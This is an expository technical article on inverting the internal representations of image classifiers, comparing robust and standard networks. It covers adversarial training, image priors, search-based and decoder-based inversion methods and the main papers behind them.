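# Inverting the Representations of Image Classifiers, and What It Shows About Robust and Standard Networks

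## Representations, adversarial training and the idea of inversion

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "container ship". Almost all image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the parameters) come from training on labelled pictures. Between the pixels and the label, the network computes many intermediate lists of numbers. Inverting the network means starting from one of those lists and searching for a picture that produces it. Researchers do this because people can't interpret a list of two thousand numbers by reading it, but they may learn a good deal from a picture. How much they learn depends heavily on how the network was trained. Simple search procedures produce recognisable pictures from networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to their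 input, but fail on ordinary networks.

### From pixels to logits

ResNet-50, a common network design, usually takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With three brightness values per pixel, that makes 150,528 numbers. The first layer computes weighted sums of neighbouring values, the next layer does the same with the results, and so on through about fifty layers. Between layers, a function called ReLU sets every negative value to zero, and at several points the network reduces the number of grid positions. Before the last layer, 2,048 numbers remain. The last layer computes one weighted sum of these for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

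*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) defines the representation R(x) of an image x as the activations of the penultimate layer, which in ResNet-50 are 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier then scores each class by a weighted sum of these numbers, so any nonlinear processing that helps separate dogs from crabs has to happen by the time the network has computed R(x). The activations of earlier layers and the logits are also representations, and one can try to invert any of them.

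A continuous map from 150,528 numbers to 2,048 cannot give every image its own representation. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to ReLU, which maps both −1 and −5 to zero, and subsampling, which drops positions. All the images that share one value at some layer form the preimage of that value. Preimages grow towards the output because images with the same R(x) must have the same logits, and images with the same logits must get the same label, but images with the same label can differ at every earlier stage.

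Some of this merging is desirable, since a classifier should treat a dog in sunlight and the same dog in shade alike, but networks also merge images that no person would. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that discards nothing until its last step. Its output has as many numbers as its input. The classifier uses 1,000 of them as logits for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and ignores the rest. They combined the logits from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture had exactly the logits of the first photograph but looked like the second. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a well-known conventional design, so poor accuracy does not explain the result. A gradient search produced the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152.

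Engstrom and colleagues found the same thing one layer earlier. They adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its representation in the penultimate layer nearly matched that of an unrelated photograph. With a standard network, the adjusted photograph still looked almost exactly like the original.

### Inversion as a question

Since many images share a representation, "undo the network" has no single answer. The sensible question is which images the network would treat as this one. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, put it as a search. Given the representation R(x₀) of an original image x₀, find the image x that minimises

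‖R(x) − R(x₀)‖² + λ·P(x)

The first term measures how far the candidate's representation is from the target. The second is an image prior, a penalty P on pictures that do not look like photographs, weighted by λ. Their best-known illustration shows five images reconstructed from the 1,000 logits of one photograph. The images differ, but they are practically equivalent for the network. (They call the logit layer penultimate because they count the softmax as the last.)

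Ideally one would inspect the whole preimage. The representation keeps the features that all images in the preimage share and discards those that vary among them. If every image in the preimage of a dog's representation showed the dog facing left, the representation would encode the direction. In practice a search returns only one or a few of these images, and which ones it returns depends on the starting image and the prior as well as on the network. Much of the argument about inversion is about this limitation.

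### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with a change too small to see that alters a network's prediction. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect; the change has to be tailored to the network. Yet a second network often misclassified the same altered images, even if it had different layers or was trained on different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that networks give these wrong answers with high confidence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the illustration of a panda photograph that a network labels correctly and a second picture, indistinguishable to a person, that it labels differently.

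Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) point out in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that the ideal set of allowed changes would contain every change that doesn't affect how a person labels the image, but that nobody can write this set down. Researchers instead count a change as small if the changed image stays within a ball of radius ε around the original. They measure the distance by either the largest change to any single value (the L∞ norm) or the square root of the summed squared changes (the L2 norm). Engstrom and colleagues use the L2 norm with ε = 3, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, moves each value by about 0.008, or two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

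An adversarial example changes a network's output by altering the input in a way that should not matter. The pictures that Jacobsen and colleagues made show the opposite fault, where the output stays the same even though the input has changed in a way that should matter. The same network can have both faults, and fixing one does not fix the other. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that classifiers trained to resist changes within an ε-ball were more likely than undefended ones to ignore changes that altered the true label. Robust networks are therefore also many-to-one, and they sometimes give the same output for inputs with different true labels.

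### The two training objectives

Standard training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ; x, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x with labels y. The loss L is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The robust objective puts a worst case inside the average:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

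For every image the inner maximum picks the allowed change δ that does the most damage, and the parameters have to do well even so. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this formula the basis of adversarial training. They approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point in the ε-ball around the image.
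2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and take a step that way.
3. If the step has left the ball, move back to the nearest image inside it. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

The training procedure then updates the parameters on the altered image as if it were an ordinary example. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss.) The loop that alters the image can also invert representations if one replaces the loss with the distance between representations and takes steps that reduce it.

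Engstrom and colleagues trained with seven steps of length 0.5, enough to get from the original image to the edge of a ball of radius 3. These steps add several gradient computations to each parameter update, which makes robust training slow.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, though they allow that isolated worse points may exist. A network called robust on this basis has only been shown to resist the attacks tried against it.

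Engstrom and colleagues report these accuracies for their ResNet-50 networks. Restricted ImageNet is a simpler version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and crab.

| Training | Dataset | Ordinary images | Under PGD attack, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Restricted ImageNet | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Robust | Restricted ImageNet | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| Standard | ImageNet | 76.1% | 0.1% |
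| Robust | ImageNet | 57.9% | 35.2% |

Robust networks have lower ordinary accuracy than standard ones, by nearly 6 points on the easy task and 18 on the hard one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, saw the same decline on several datasets. They also found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were very few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but this benefit disappeared as the training set grew. Methods that discourage a model from using shortcuts also often lower its accuracy on data like its training set, according to *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026).

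### Robust and non-robust features

One explanation for robust networks' lower accuracy on unaltered images is that standard networks rely on signals that help predict the label but are easily disrupted by small changes to the image, and robust networks can't rely on these. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) formalizes this for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It defines a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature could measure how furry an image looks, or the strength of a faint pattern that no person would notice.

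- A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label: E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- It is *robustly useful* if it still does after the worst allowed change to each image: E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
- A *useful, non-robust* feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Standard training does not favor robust features over non-robust ones, because only a feature's correlation with the label lowers the loss. Under the robust objective, relying on a non-robust feature can increase the loss, because the adversary can perturb the input so that the feature is anticorrelated with the correct label.

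Tsipras and colleagues give an artificial dataset simple enough to work this out by hand. Each example has one strong feature, equal to the label 95% of the time and to its opposite otherwise, and many weak ones, say 10,000. Each weak feature is 0.03 times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1, so on its own it guesses the label correctly about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01 but leaves the signal at 0.03. The average therefore gives the right label more than 99% of the time, and a classifier trained only for accuracy will use it.

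An adversary who can shift every value by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The strong feature, with its values of +1 and −1, is barely affected. In terms of the definitions above, its correlation with the label falls from 0.90 to 0.84 at worst, while each weak feature's correlation falls from 0.03 to −0.03. Tsipras and colleagues prove that on this data any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however many examples it trains on. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

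An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that photographs resemble this toy example. They picked a new label at random for each training image and added a small adversarial change that made a standard network output that label. They then used the new label as the correct one. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it reached good accuracy on ordinary test images with their correct labels. Since only the small changes connected the images to their new labels, those changes must have carried real information about the classes.

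This shows that useful non-robust features exist in standard datasets, but not that they cause all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues mention a way to construct adversarial examples that do not exploit such features. They also concede that their definition is looser than the intuition behind it, because a robust feature mixed with a useless, fragile one can count as useful and non-robust. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival account, based on the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

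### Scores for comparing images

Studies of inversion lean on four scores.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares two images by their average squared pixel difference, on a logarithmic scale where higher means closer. PSNR can be high even when two images look very different. For example, blurring a photograph changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little.

*Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) introduced the structural similarity index, or SSIM. SSIM compares small windows of two images for brightness, contrast and pattern, then averages the results. Identical images score 1.

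LPIPS compares two images by feeding them through a trained network and adding up the differences between their activations at several layers, so a lower score means the images are closer. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) fitted the LPIPS weights to human judgements of similarity and found that such deep features matched people's choices far better than PSNR or SSIM. However, LPIPS usually uses a standard classifier as its backbone, and adversarial changes fool such networks.

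FID compares two sets of images, not individual pairs. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) run both sets through the Inception-v3 classifier, summarise each set's activations by their mean and covariance, and compute the distance between the two summaries. A low FID means that the generated images, as a group, resemble real ones.

### Two networks, one set of labels

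The standard and robust ResNet-50s score 98.0% and 92.4% on Restricted ImageNet, so both must correctly classify the same image in at least 90% of the test set. On full ImageNet, the gap between standard and robust networks is too wide to treat them as equally accurate. When two networks mostly agree on labels, we can't tell from the labels whether a network recognized a dog by its ears and fur or by a pattern people can't see. With inversion, we can examine the images that share a representation. What can we learn from these inversions about the features that two similarly accurate networks use?

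## Inverting by searching for a matching image

Searching for an image with a given representation requires only the network, the target representation and a way to compute gradients with respect to the pixels. The search starts from some image, measures the error between its representation and the target, and adjusts the pixels in small steps that reduce the error, as training does with a network's parameters.

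### The procedure and its settings

1. Choose a layer.
2. Feed the original image x₀ through the network and record R(x₀). The search makes no further use of x₀.
3. Choose a starting image x.
4. Compute the objective ‖R(x) − R(x₀)‖² + λ·P(x), the matching error plus the weighted penalty.
5. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels and move x a short way against it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the objective stops falling or a set number of steps is up.

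Which layer to invert depends on the question. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Inverting the first few layers recovered almost the exact photograph, which reveals little about how the network recognises things but is a good check that the search works. The later convolutional layers gave faithful but fuzzier pictures. The fully connected layers gave rearranged parts like those in the original. For example, one flamingo became several flamingos of different sizes. The penultimate layer is the one to invert for studying what the final decision rests on, because the logits are weighted sums of its activations.

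Most researchers use the squared Euclidean distance, which is smooth and simple. Its raw size is hard to interpret because activations can be far larger in one layer than in another. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore divide it by ‖R(x₀)‖², so that a perfect match scores 0 and a representation of all zeros scores 1. A given λ then has roughly the same effect at every layer. In *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two representations and ignores their lengths. This suits their retrieval task, in which they try to work out from brain recordings what picture a person was looking at and also rank images by cosine similarity.

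The search usually starts from random noise, because noise contains nothing of the original image. Different noise also leads to different pictures, and if each search has found a good match, the differences show what the representation does not determine. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, an extended version of their first paper, checked whether the searches succeeded by using 24 starts for each of 24 photographs. Except under their strongest penalty, the matching error varied by only about 0.02 between starts, so the pictures were about equally good matches. Engstrom and colleagues also start from unrelated photographs, which is a harder test because anything left over from the starting photograph is easy to see.

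The search wastes time if its steps are too small and overshoots if they are too large. Mahendran and Vedaldi calculate the step that would cancel their brightness penalty all at once, and start with a hundredth of that step. Their method then adjusts each pixel's step according to the size of its recent gradients and carries over some of the previous step (momentum). With these adjustments, 300 steps are enough for every layer they tried. Engstrom and colleagues take 10,000 steps of size 1. They formally keep the image within an L2 distance of 1,000 from the starting image, but this limit has no effect because two 224-by-224 images with values from 0 to 1 can't be more than 388 apart.

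The penalty's weight, λ, should be larger for deeper layers. In their first paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi raised λ a hundredfold and measured the matching error as a percentage of the typical distance between the representations of two different photographs. The error rose from 10% to 41% at AlexNet's first layer, but only from 10.5% to 15.5% at the penultimate layer. Deep representations leave so much of the image undetermined that the search can satisfy a strong penalty and still nearly match the target.

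A small study in the extended paper supports the same rule. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of inversions made with no penalty, a weak penalty or a strong penalty, and asked which inversion's content was easier to understand. People preferred some penalty at every layer tested, and a strong one at very deep layers.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels and the network computes R(x) = x₁ + x₂. The original image is (0.8, 0.2), so the target is 1. Without a penalty, the search minimises (x₁ + x₂ − 1)². The gradient is 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for both pixels, so every step changes both by the same amount.

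Starting from the black image (0, 0), the search raises both pixels equally until they add up to 1, at (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (0.1, 0.7), where the sum is 0.2 short, it adds 0.1 to each pixel and ends at (0.2, 0.8). Both results match the target exactly, but neither is the original, and in (0.2, 0.8) the bright and dark pixels have swapped places.

The preimage here is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. R(x) depends only on the sum of the pixels, so the search never changes their difference, which stayed at 0 from the first start and at −0.6 from the second. Only a start with a difference of 0.6 would lead back to (0.8, 0.2). Something similar happens when the inversion of a standard network matches its target but still looks like the photograph the search began with. Gradient steps change an image only in ways that affect R(x), so whatever doesn't affect R(x) stays as it was in the starting image.

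The example also shows why step size matters. A step of η times the gradient multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 4η. With η = 0.1, the error falls below 1% of its initial size after ten steps. With η = 0.25, it reaches zero in one step, and with η above 0.5, it grows without limit.

With an added penalty for unevenness, λ(x₁ − x₂)², the search reaches (0.5, 0.5) from every starting point. This answer matches the target and has zero penalty. It is unique, but it is not the original image, and its evenness comes from the penalty. A penalty on brightness, λ(x₁² + x₂²), also gives a single answer. With λ = 0.1, that answer is about (0.476, 0.476), whose sum of 0.952 falls short of the target of 1.

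### What each prior adds

Some networks normalise their activations, so doubling an image's contrast doesn't change the output. Matching the target then doesn't keep the pixel values within a sensible range. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore add a norm penalty, the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values measured from the average, which limits the brightness range without favouring any shapes. The high power means that a pixel at half the limit adds only a sixty-fourth as much to the penalty as one at the limit, so moderate values are barely penalised.

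Their more important penalty is total variation, which charges for differences between neighbouring pixels:

P(x) = Σ [ (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² ]^{β/2}

In the usual version of total variation, β is 1. A rise in brightness from 0 to 1 along a row then adds 1 to the penalty, whether it happens in one jump or in ten small steps. The matching image with the lowest penalty packs the change into a tight outline around a few points, which produces bright spikes at the positions that the network samples. With β = 2, a single jump still adds 1, but ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. The spikes disappear and the edges look washed out. Total variation adds smoothness, which the deeper layers of a classifier mostly discard.

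Random shifts constrain the search without a penalty term. Before each step, the search moves the candidate image by a few pixels, so the image must match the target at many small offsets. Mahendran and Vedaldi took the idea from Google's "inceptionism" pictures and found that it made results crisper, because it makes up for the positions that the network skips. They shift by up to about a quarter of the spacing between the layer's sampling positions, then turn the shifts off for the final 50 steps. Li and colleagues use random crops of the candidate in much the same way. Their search assumes that an image should keep its representation when the frame moves, which the target does not require, although they list the search as having no prior.

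Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, replaced the penalty with a second network, a generator that turns a fixed block of random noise into an image. The search adjusts the generator's two million parameters instead of the pixels, starting from random values. They did not train the generator on a collection of photographs.

Such a generator can produce almost any image, but it still restricts the search because it fits some images faster than others. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted generators to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels scrambled, and pure noise. The error fell much faster for the first two than for the last two. A search that stops early therefore tends to return an image with photograph-like structure. When they fitted a generator to a photograph damaged by JPEG compression, the output was free of blocky artefacts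 after 2,400 steps but contained them after 50,000.

Ulyanov and colleagues inverted AlexNet this way and compared the results by eye with those of other methods. The pictures were much clearer than those made with total variation, especially at the first two fully connected layers, where total variation gave noisy images. The researchers also judged the pictures at least as natural as the output of a trained decoder, which tended towards an average picture. The generator's contribution comes from its architecture, which applies the same filters everywhere and so favours images in which small patches resemble one another. Each image takes several minutes to compute on a graphics processor.

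Guided diffusion brings in far more. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, and it can generate a picture by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. Li and colleagues use one trained on ImageNet. At each of 1,000 steps, they:

- let the model predict the finished image from the current noisy one, and blend the two
- take 64 random crops of the blend and measure how far their features are from the target
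- compute the gradient of that distance, together with smoothness and brightness penalties, with respect to the noisy image
- shift the model's next step against the gradient.

The model contributes what it has learned about the objects, textures and layouts in ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues conclude from their examples that stronger priors can make pictures more plausible "while changing identity, pose, or layout". They chose the examples partly for visual quality, so the examples show that such changes happen but not how often.

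| Search | What it adjusts | Distance | Outside assumptions | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, extended paper | Pixels | Squared Euclidean, normalised | Brightness range, smoothness, shifts | 300, then 50 without shifts |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Pixels | Euclidean | None | 10,000 |
| Li and colleagues, direct | Pixels | Cosine | Random crops | 2,500 |
| Li and colleagues, untrained generator | Generator's parameters | Cosine | Generator's architecture | 3,000 |
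| Li and colleagues, guided diffusion | Each denoising step | Half the squared angle | Trained model, smoothness, brightness range, crops | 1,000 |

### The dispute over priors

Nobody in this dispute denies that standard networks need a prior to produce legible pictures. When Mahendran and Vedaldi lowered the penalty considerably, the search still matched the target very accurately, but the results had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". They defend the prior by arguing that people use classifiers on photographs and that training leaves a network's behaviour on other inputs more or less unspecified, so there is little reason to study that behaviour. The prior narrows the question to which photograph-like images share a representation.

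Engstrom and colleagues object that when a prior helps shape a picture, its contribution is hard to separate from the network's, and they call such inversions not fully faithful to the model. They also warn that in pictures of single features, a prior may suppress something the representation contains. This matters a great deal for standard networks, because they may rely on faint, fine-grained patterns. A smoothness penalty will remove those patterns and leave the parts that people recognise, which can mislead someone into concluding that the network recognises images the way people do.

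The objection is more serious for some priors than for others. Total variation contains no information about beaks, so a beak in the inversion of a spoonbill must come from the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue similarly that the large green areas in some of their pictures probably come from the networks, because their penalty treats all colours alike. This argument fails for guided diffusion, because a diffusion model trained on ImageNet can produce a beak without any information from the network being inverted. The untrained generator is an intermediate case. It contains no information about beaks, but it can make a vague shape look cleaner and more definite than the representation warrants.

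It also helps to keep the prior fixed and compare networks. Under the same kind of penalty, the deepest layers of VGG-VD-16, a 16-layer network, often gave more magnified pictures than those of other networks. In one case, a monkey's eye came out about 20% larger than in the original. Smoothness penalties favour large shapes, which have fewer edges, but the degree of magnification varied between networks even though all of them had the penalty.

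Even without a prior, the search favours some matching images over others. In the two-pixel example, the search without a penalty returned the matching image nearest to its starting point, a preference that came from the search rather than the network. The search that Engstrom and colleagues use has the same limitation. But nothing in it favours photographs, so when it produces a recognisable picture from a robust network, a prior cannot be the reason.

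### Source-grounded inversion

Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, proposes a method that doesn't search for a matching image. Shu argues that matching the target can't single out one image, and that the search shouldn't compute the network's derivatives at the candidate images, which may be nothing like the photograph that produced the target. Shu's method instead computes all derivatives at that photograph and carries the chosen feature back through the network one block at a time.

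Ordinary backpropagation moves in the right direction but gives the wrong quantity. Take a block that multiplies its input by 10. An input of 0.5 gives 5, and to recover the input one has to divide by 10. Backpropagation multiplies by the derivative and returns 50. Here multiplying by 0.01 would repair the result. In a real network the repair is a matrix that differs from block to block, and Shu estimates it from examples:

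1. Run a set of photographs, usually 4,096, through the network. At each boundary between blocks, backpropagate the activations of the next boundary.
2. Fit a linear map from this backward signal to the activations that the photographs really produced. This is a regression with an exact formula, so it needs no training loop.
3. One map can't suit every photograph, since different ReLUs are active for each. So carry the estimate forward through the block's derivative, compare it with the activations at the next boundary, and backpropagate the mismatch. Fit a second linear map that predicts the remaining error from it.
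4. To invert a feature, run its photograph through the network, set everything in the layer except the chosen feature to zero, and apply both maps at each boundary until the pixels.

Steps 1 to 3 happen once per network. After that, every inversion takes a single backward pass.

Shu compared the method with a search on 16 photographs, using a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The search took 2,000 steps from each of three starts, with total variation, a norm penalty and shifts of four pixels. Its pictures had representations close to the target, with a cosine similarity of 0.958, but the pictures themselves had a cosine similarity of only 0.035 with the original photographs and 0.101 with pictures from different starts. The new method reached 0.939 with the originals and took 0.14 seconds per picture, compared with 24.4 for the search. Plain backpropagation and a single map from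 the target layer straight to the pixels both scored close to zero on the same network (0.07 for the map), so the method needs the repair at every block.

Shu acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because the search has only the target representation, while the new method also has the derivatives at the original photograph. To test how much this matters, Shu inverted the representation of photograph A using the derivatives at photograph B. On ResNet18, the result had a similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A. The derivatives depend on which ReLUs were active for B, and that pattern evidently holds enough information to reproduce B, whatever the representation contains.

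The chosen feature does have some influence on the picture. A feature of all zeros gives a blank picture, and different channels from the same photograph give different pictures. Shu concludes that the photograph's local derivatives are part of what an inverse is, and does not treat likeness to the original as proof of correctness. That position is consistent, but it does not address what a representation contains. If A's representation can yield a picture of B, a sharp picture of A is no evidence that A's representation contains the details in that picture.

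The method's speed comes with several limitations. It can't invert a representation that didn't come from a photograph, such as the average of two representations or one predicted from a brain recording. It needs new maps whenever the network's parameters change, and these take up 0.8 gigabytes for ResNet18 and 15.5 for the larger ConvNeXt-B. Results are weaker on transformers, a newer family of networks that process an image as a set of patches. Similarity to the original averaged 0.70 for the transformer ViT-B/32 and 0.50 for Swin-T. ViT-B/32 also needs many calibration photographs, and its score fell to 0.13 with 512 instead of 4,096. The method returns only one picture per feature, so it can't show which different images a network treats as the same. Mahendran and Vedaldi restarted their search to learn this.

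## Inverting with a trained decoder or generator

A search has to start from scratch for every representation. The alternative is to train a second network, a decoder, that turns representations back into images:

1. Feed many photographs through the classifier and store each photograph x with its representation R(x).
2. Train the decoder g to predict x from R(x).
3. To invert a new representation, run the decoder on it once.

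Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet on ImageNet images. The decoder for the logits passes the 1,000 numbers through three fully connected layers, arranges the result on a 4 by 4 grid, and doubles the grid's size five times to produce an image of 128 by 128 pixels. Training takes up to 60 passes through the dataset, but each inversion then takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search by Mahendran and Vedaldi. A decoder also doesn't need the classifier's gradients, so it can invert a network that one can only query, or a hand-designed image descriptor that has no gradients.

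### Why squared error gives blur

The simplest training objective is the squared pixel error, E‖x − g(R(x))‖². If several photographs share a representation, the decoder has to return the same picture for all of them, and the picture with the lowest average squared error is their mean.

Suppose that, for the earlier network with R(x) = x₁ + x₂, the only photographs with a sum of 1 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally common. A decoder that guesses (0.5, 0.5) is always off by 0.5 in both pixels, so its squared error is 0.5. A decoder that picks one of the two photographs at random returns a sharp picture, but its squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so its expected error is 1. Minimising squared error therefore favours an even grey that looks like neither photograph. In a real image, the same averaging causes blur wherever the representation doesn't determine the exact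 position of an edge or a hair.

Blau and Michaeli (2017) prove in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that the factor of two holds in general. If the original and the decoder's sample are independent draws from the photographs that fit the features, they have the same mean and variance. The expected squared distance between them is then twice the variance, while the expected squared distance from the original to the mean is the variance itself. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by about 3 decibels, and a decoder never has to lose more than this to produce pictures with the statistics of real photographs.

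Picking the single most probable image does not solve this problem. Blau and Michaeli added noise to pictures drawn from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank squares, then chose the most probable original for each. As the noise increased, they chose blanks more often. A blank is thousands of times more probable than any particular digit image because the blanks are all identical, while each digit image is slightly different.

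Replacing squared error with a better measure of likeness doesn't remove the conflict either. Blau and Michaeli show that, for any such measure, lowering the average error beyond some limit makes the output easier to tell from real photographs, although the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture what an image depicts. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, describe the same factor of two in image compression, where blending the mean with a sample gives the best compromises under squared error. In the two-pixel example, a blend halfway between the mean and the sample has an expected error of 0.625, so it adds only a quarter of the extra error that the full sample adds over the mean.

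### What the average picture reveals

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders to produce the average of the photographs that fit a representation. Anything sharp in the average is common to those photographs, and the amount of blur shows how much they differ. The decoders recovered colours and the rough positions of objects from every layer of AlexNet, including the logits, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's searches had lost both in the higher layers. When Dosovitskiy and Brox changed a red apple to green or blue, their decoder still recovered the new colour from the logits. Setting the five largest logits to zero damaged the reconstruction less than keeping only those five, so most of this information was in the scores of unlikely classes.

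They also trained AlexNet together with the decoder, and the pictures reconstructed from the higher layers became much more accurate. A good part of the blur therefore came from what AlexNet had discarded in learning to classify, not from the small size of its layers.

However, an average of matching images need not match the target. In the two-pixel example it does, because the network only adds. If the network computed x₁² + x₂² instead, both photographs would give 1, but their mean would give 0.5. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, measured this effect at AlexNet's first fully connected layer, expressing each error as a percentage of the typical distance between two different photographs. A decoder trained on pixel error alone had an error of 46% in the pixels but 79% in the representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi's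 search, which looks for an image that matches the representation, had an error of 80% in the pixels and 19% in the representation, so a low error in one does not imply a low error in the other.

### Feature and adversarial losses

The 2016 decoder pursues both aims, with a training loss of three parts:

L = λ_img·L_img + λ_feat·L_feat + λ_adv·L_adv

The image loss is the squared pixel error. The feature loss is the squared distance between the activations of the decoder's picture and the original in a fixed network, here at the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. This loss is small when a hair is slightly out of place but large when fur is missing. The adversarial loss comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the decoder's pictures from real photographs, while the decoder is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real.

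Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the parts in turn to find out what each contributes:

- With the image loss alone, the pictures are blurry.
- With the image and adversarial losses, they are sharp but show things that were not in the photograph, because any realistic picture that roughly fits the blurry guess will satisfy both losses.
- Without the adversarial loss, they are very noisy, because many unnatural images have nearly the right features.
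- Without the image loss, they are good, but there are flaws at the borders and training is less stable.

At the first fully connected layer, the full loss gave errors of 55% in the pixels and 48% in the representation. Dosovitskiy and Brox also fed decoded pictures back through AlexNet and decoded the result, repeating this several times. Pictures from the full-loss decoder changed little, while those from the pixel-only decoder soon diverged from the originals.

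A comparison network trained on video without class labels also worked, so supervised training is not essential. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that even the features of unsupervised networks agree well with human judgements of similarity.

Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison of losses on a standard AlexNet in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, which is mainly about decoders for robust networks. Using all three losses instead of only the pixel loss worsened PSNR from 17.6 to 15.1 but improved LPIPS from 0.624 to 0.547. With only the pixel and feature losses, LPIPS was 0.713, worse than with the pixel loss alone.

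The 2016 decoder still returns only one picture for each representation. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that adding random noise as an input would not change this, because each representation is paired with a single photograph in training and the loss does not reward varied outputs.

### Starting from a pretrained generator

Diffusion models can produce many different pictures for one representation because they start from random noise. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) steers a pretrained diffusion model with a classifier's features. It uses the ControlNet design, which freezes the diffusion model and attaches a trainable copy of some of its blocks. The copy receives the features and adds its output to that of the frozen blocks. The weights of the connecting layers start at zero, so the copy does not affect the generated images at first, and training gradually teaches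 the model to follow the features. Unlike the guided diffusion used by Li and colleagues, this method needs no gradients from the classifier at inversion time.

Neukirch and colleagues inverted the representations of 10,000 ImageNet photographs in each of three classifiers. ResNet-50's top prediction was the same for the resulting picture as for the original in 63% of cases. The figures were 76% and 81% for two newer networks, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, whose pictures also matched the originals more closely in colour and texture.

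These results are for the layer just before the penultimate one, where ResNet-50 has a 7 by 7 grid of positions with 2,048 numbers at each. Averaging over the positions gives the 2,048 numbers of the penultimate representation. When Neukirch and colleagues supplied only these averages, agreement on the first choice fell to 22%. The pictures looked reasonably natural, but most of them were not preimages, since images with the same penultimate representation always get the same label.

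Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, use a pretrained generator differently. Their method, FIA-Flow, uses an autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers (its latent) and another expands the latent back into an image. An alignment network predicts the latent from the features. Expanding this prediction directly gives a blurry picture, so another network, which starts from the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, first corrects the predicted latent in one step.

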